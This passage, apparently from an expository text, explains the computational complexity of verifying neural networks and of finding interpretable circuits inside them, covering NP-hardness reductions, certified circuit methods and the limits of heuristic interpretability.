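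She can find the worst error without trying every pair of numbers. Once she fixes which units are active (have a positive sum), the output is a linear function of the inputs. Three units allow at most eight combinations, and linear programming, a fast standard method, finds the largest error for each. If both numbers lie between 0 and 100, the largest error is 7.9, which occurs when the numbers are 100 and 0.

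A ReLU network with k units can have up to 2^k combinations of active and inactive units. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any allowed input to such a network produces an output in a given range, so no method avoids this kind of growth in general unless P = NP. Katz and colleagues had claimed this result in 2017, but a component of their proof that was supposed to exclude input values between true and false let them all through.

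The corrected proof turns a logical formula into a network with one hidden layer. Take the formula from the section on Bayesian inference:

(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c) and (not a or b or not c)

1. The network has one input for each variable, between 0 (false) and 1 (true).
2. For each input x, two units compute ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2), which is the distance of x from 1/2. It reaches its maximum of 1/2 only when x is 0 or 1.
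3. For each clause, one unit computes a penalty. For the second clause this is ReLU(1 − (1 − a) − (1 − b) − c). When the inputs are 0 or 1, the penalty is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds.
4. The output is the sum of the distances minus the sum of the penalties.

The output can reach 3/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. Setting all three variables to true gives 3/2, while setting them all to false breaks the first clause and gives 1/2. A formula with 50 variables and 200 clauses becomes a network of only 300 hidden units, so a fast way to check such networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays hard even if the weights are limited to zero, one positive number and one negative number.

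The opposite question, whether the output stays below 3/2 on every input, is coNP-complete. A problem is in coNP if every no answer has a short certificate, which here is an input that reaches 3/2. The claim that a model is right on its whole domain has the same form. One wrong answer refutes it, but if every true claim of this kind had a short proof, NP would equal coNP, which most theorists doubt.

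Checking also requires a precise definition of a right answer. Bollig remarks that anyone who could write down exactly when a picture shows a dog would probably not need a neural network. Verification researchers therefore tend to check properties that are easier to define, such as whether a picture keeps the same label after small changes.

### The cost of explaining different kinds of model

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea of comparing kinds of model by how hard it is to answer questions about their decisions. One of its examples is a journal's automatic system that rejects any submission with more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points. Those two features guarantee rejection, whatever else the submission contains.

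| Question about one decision | Decision trees and similar diagrams | Linear classifiers | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most k features reverse it? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do these particular features guarantee it? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Do any k features guarantee it? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy |

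These results are consistent with the common opinion that neural networks are harder to interpret than trees or linear models. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that computational complexity is the right definition of interpretability. A program can quickly answer questions about a tree with a million branches, but no person could understand the whole tree.

### Searching inside the network

These questions concern a model's input features. Interpretability researchers also look for circuits, which in their usage are parts of a trained network that produce a particular behaviour, unlike the circuits of logic gates in earlier sections. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed the search for circuits in multilayer perceptrons, the kind of feed-forward network that also sits inside every transformer layer.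 Their definitions include:

- A sufficient circuit is a set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network after the researcher removes all the others.
- A minimal circuit is a sufficient circuit with no smaller sufficient circuit inside it.
- A necessary circuit consists of neurons that every minimal sufficient circuit shares.

Each definition has a local version, for particular known inputs, and a global version, for all inputs.

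A toy network from *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows how much these definitions can differ. It takes two bits, x and y. Components 1 to 6 compute y, x, x, x ⊕ y, x ⊕ y and 0. The operation ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its two bits is 1. The network combines all six results with ⊕, and equal terms cancel, so the output is always y.

| Circuit | What happens when components are removed |
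|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Removing component 1 breaks it, but removing 2 and 3 together does not |
| 1, 2, 3 | Removing any one breaks it, but removing 2 and 3 together does not |
| 2, 4 | Removing either or both breaks it, so it is minimal |
| 1 | It is minimal, and also the smallest possible |

The two minimal circuits share no components, so no component is necessary. They also suggest different explanations, because component 1 copies y, while components 2 and 4 calculate it from x and x ⊕ y.

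Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a sufficient circuit of limited size is NP-hard even for a single input. A researcher can easily test one candidate by running it, but there are very many candidates, such as the roughly 10^53 sets of 34 neurons in a layer of 512. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, because it is W[1]-hard for parameters that include depth. Under standard assumptions, Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of efficient approximation for the hard queries, including algorithms that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit and those that are right with high probability.

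The global version, which asks whether some small circuit agrees with the network on every input, is probably harder still. It is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Even checking one proposed circuit is hard. Suppose we allow the formula network only inputs of 0 and 1, and pass its output y through a new final neuron that computes ReLU(y − 1/2). This neuron outputs a positive number if the formula holds and 0 if it fails. If we remove the neuron, the output is always 0, so the remaining circuit agrees with the network on every input exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula.

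One useful kind of circuit, the quasi-minimal circuit, is still easy to find. It is sufficient and contains at least one known breaking point, a neuron whose removal makes the circuit fail. To find one for a given input, a program lists the neurons in any order. The full list is sufficient and the empty list is not, since otherwise there would be nothing to explain. The program tests the first half of the list, then tries a shorter list if that half is sufficient and a longer one if it isn't. It continues until it has two lists that differ by one neuron, of which only the longer is sufficient. The longer list is the circuit, and the extra neuron is its breaking point. For a million neurons, this takes about 20 tests. The circuit may still contain many superfluous neurons, like the circuit of five components in the toy network.

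### What the recent guarantees cover

Hadad and colleagues developed a way to find circuits that provably agree with a network throughout a continuous range of inputs. They run the network and a candidate circuit side by side on the same input and use a verification program to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance. The search removes one component at a time and keeps each removal that passes this check. For comparison, they ran the same search but checked agreement only on sampled inputs:

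| Images | Time with samples | Circuits that hold throughout the range | Time with proofs | Average circuit size, samples / proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.2 seconds | 46.5% | 50 minutes | 16 / 19 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.3 seconds | 19.2% | 10 minutes | 13 / 16 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.1 seconds | 27.6% | 17 minutes | 29 / 30 |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 0.01 seconds | 9.5% | 3 minutes | 6 / 7 |

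All the circuits found with proofs met the guarantee, which covers only small changes to chosen images. The networks are also small, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification programs can't handle state-of-the-art models.

Their method can also give a lower bound on the size of a circuit. It looks for blocking sets, which are groups of components that no valid circuit can leave out entirely. A valid circuit therefore can't be smaller than the smallest selection that includes at least one component from every blocking set. Finding that selection is NP-hard, but existing solvers can often do it. In some runs, the circuit from the one-at-a-time search matched the bound in size, which proves that no smaller valid circuit exists. This reasoning requires that adding components never makes a valid circuit invalid. The toy network violates this condition because component 1 works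 alone but fails when component 2 is added. Hadad and colleagues describe stricter tests of agreement that satisfy the condition.

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) guarantees instead that the circuit doesn't depend on a few arbitrary examples. The method repeatedly deletes a random part of the dataset, runs an existing search method on the rest, and keeps the components that the search selects nearly every time. If each run deletes 90% of the examples on average, and more than 95% of runs agree on whether to include a component, then no combination of up to five additions, deletions or replacements of examples can change that decision, at a stated level of confidence. This works on larger models, including the language model GPT-2 Small, because it only requires running the search many times. It does not prove that the circuit agrees with the network on new inputs,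 although in the experiments the certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate on unusual images.

In the preprint *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) asks when a system could do without one of its inputs. He proves that checking whether one input can be removed is coNP-complete when the auditor has a compact program for the system, even if the system only chooses between two actions. If some combinations of input values can't occur, finding a small enough set of inputs to keep is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

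Simas also shows how the answer depends on the domain. His digit classifier reads an image as 16 blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 held-out images, 11 blocks are enough to reproduce all its decisions. Reproducing them on all 4^16 possible combinations (about 4.3 billion) takes 15 blocks. The classifier is a decision tree, so he could prove this by comparing its branches instead of trying every combination. The proof concerns a tree's inputs, and a neural network doesn't come with a list of cases to compare.

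### Do heuristics make the guarantees unnecessary?

Researchers were finding circuits with heuristics long before anyone analysed the complexity of the search. A practical researcher could also object that the hardness proofs use networks built to encode a logical formula, which training may never produce. Kube made a similar objection to the proof about visual search. It is partly right here too, because the solvers that Hadad and colleagues used succeed on many instances of hard problems. Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that nobody yet knows what makes real networks easier.

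It is hard to know what the heuristic has found. In the experiments by Hadad and colleagues, more than half of the circuits that passed tests on samples failed on some nearby input, and on the runway images about nine in ten did. Anani and colleagues cite work by Méloux and colleagues in which paraphrasing the prompts noticeably changed the circuit that a popular method found. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two research teams that analysed the same algorithmic task and proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model, both apparently valid. Without an agreed standard, it is hard to say which is better.

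A researcher doesn't always need a proof about every input. If a circuit agrees with the network on 3,000 inputs drawn at random, she can be 95% confident that it disagrees on fewer than 0.1% of inputs from the same source. She has to draw these inputs after choosing the circuit, because a search can fit a circuit to the inputs it uses. She can check typical inputs this way with little computation, but she can't conclude that the circuit agrees with the network on rare inputs or on inputs from another source.

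### Rejecting is easier than confirming

A researcher can use a complexity limit to reject an attribution without inspecting the model's weights. Unless P = NP, no model that answers in polynomial time finds the best pizza on every menu, including closed commercial models and models that nobody has trained yet. A researcher can also reject the attribution with a single counterexample, by showing one menu and a better pizza on it than the one the model recommended.

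The theorem does not rule out the narrower claim that the model is right on every menu of 40 toppings. To confirm that claim, she would have to prove that no such menu has a pizza that beats the model's choice. There are far too many menus to check one at a time. A proof could cover many menus at once, but the coNP-hardness of checking networks suggests that no efficient method finds such a proof for every network that is always right on these menus.

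*The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) shows, by a reduction from the halting problem, that when inputs can be any length, no program can decide in general whether some input makes a state space model give a specified output. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) studies the same question for transformers and explains that uncomputability carries over to more complicated verification tasks. A program can still try inputs one after another, and will eventually find a wrong answer if there is one. If there is none, the search never ends, and no general method can always prove that no wrong answer exists. With a maximum input length and numbers of fixed precision, the search is finite but can take far too long to run.

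Some explanations are still easy to confirm despite these results. Checking the network with three ReLU units took eight cases, and someone who sets a network's weights by hand to carry out an algorithm, as Chiang and Cholak did for parity, can use the construction to prove that the network works. With a trained network, a researcher has to recover the algorithm first. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a promising way to use what she recovers. The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every input. A researcher who understands the mechanism can treat many inputs as one case, which makes the proof shorter. If she has misunderstood the mechanism, or left out a part that matters, the proof will fail or guarantee a lower accuracy than the model achieves.
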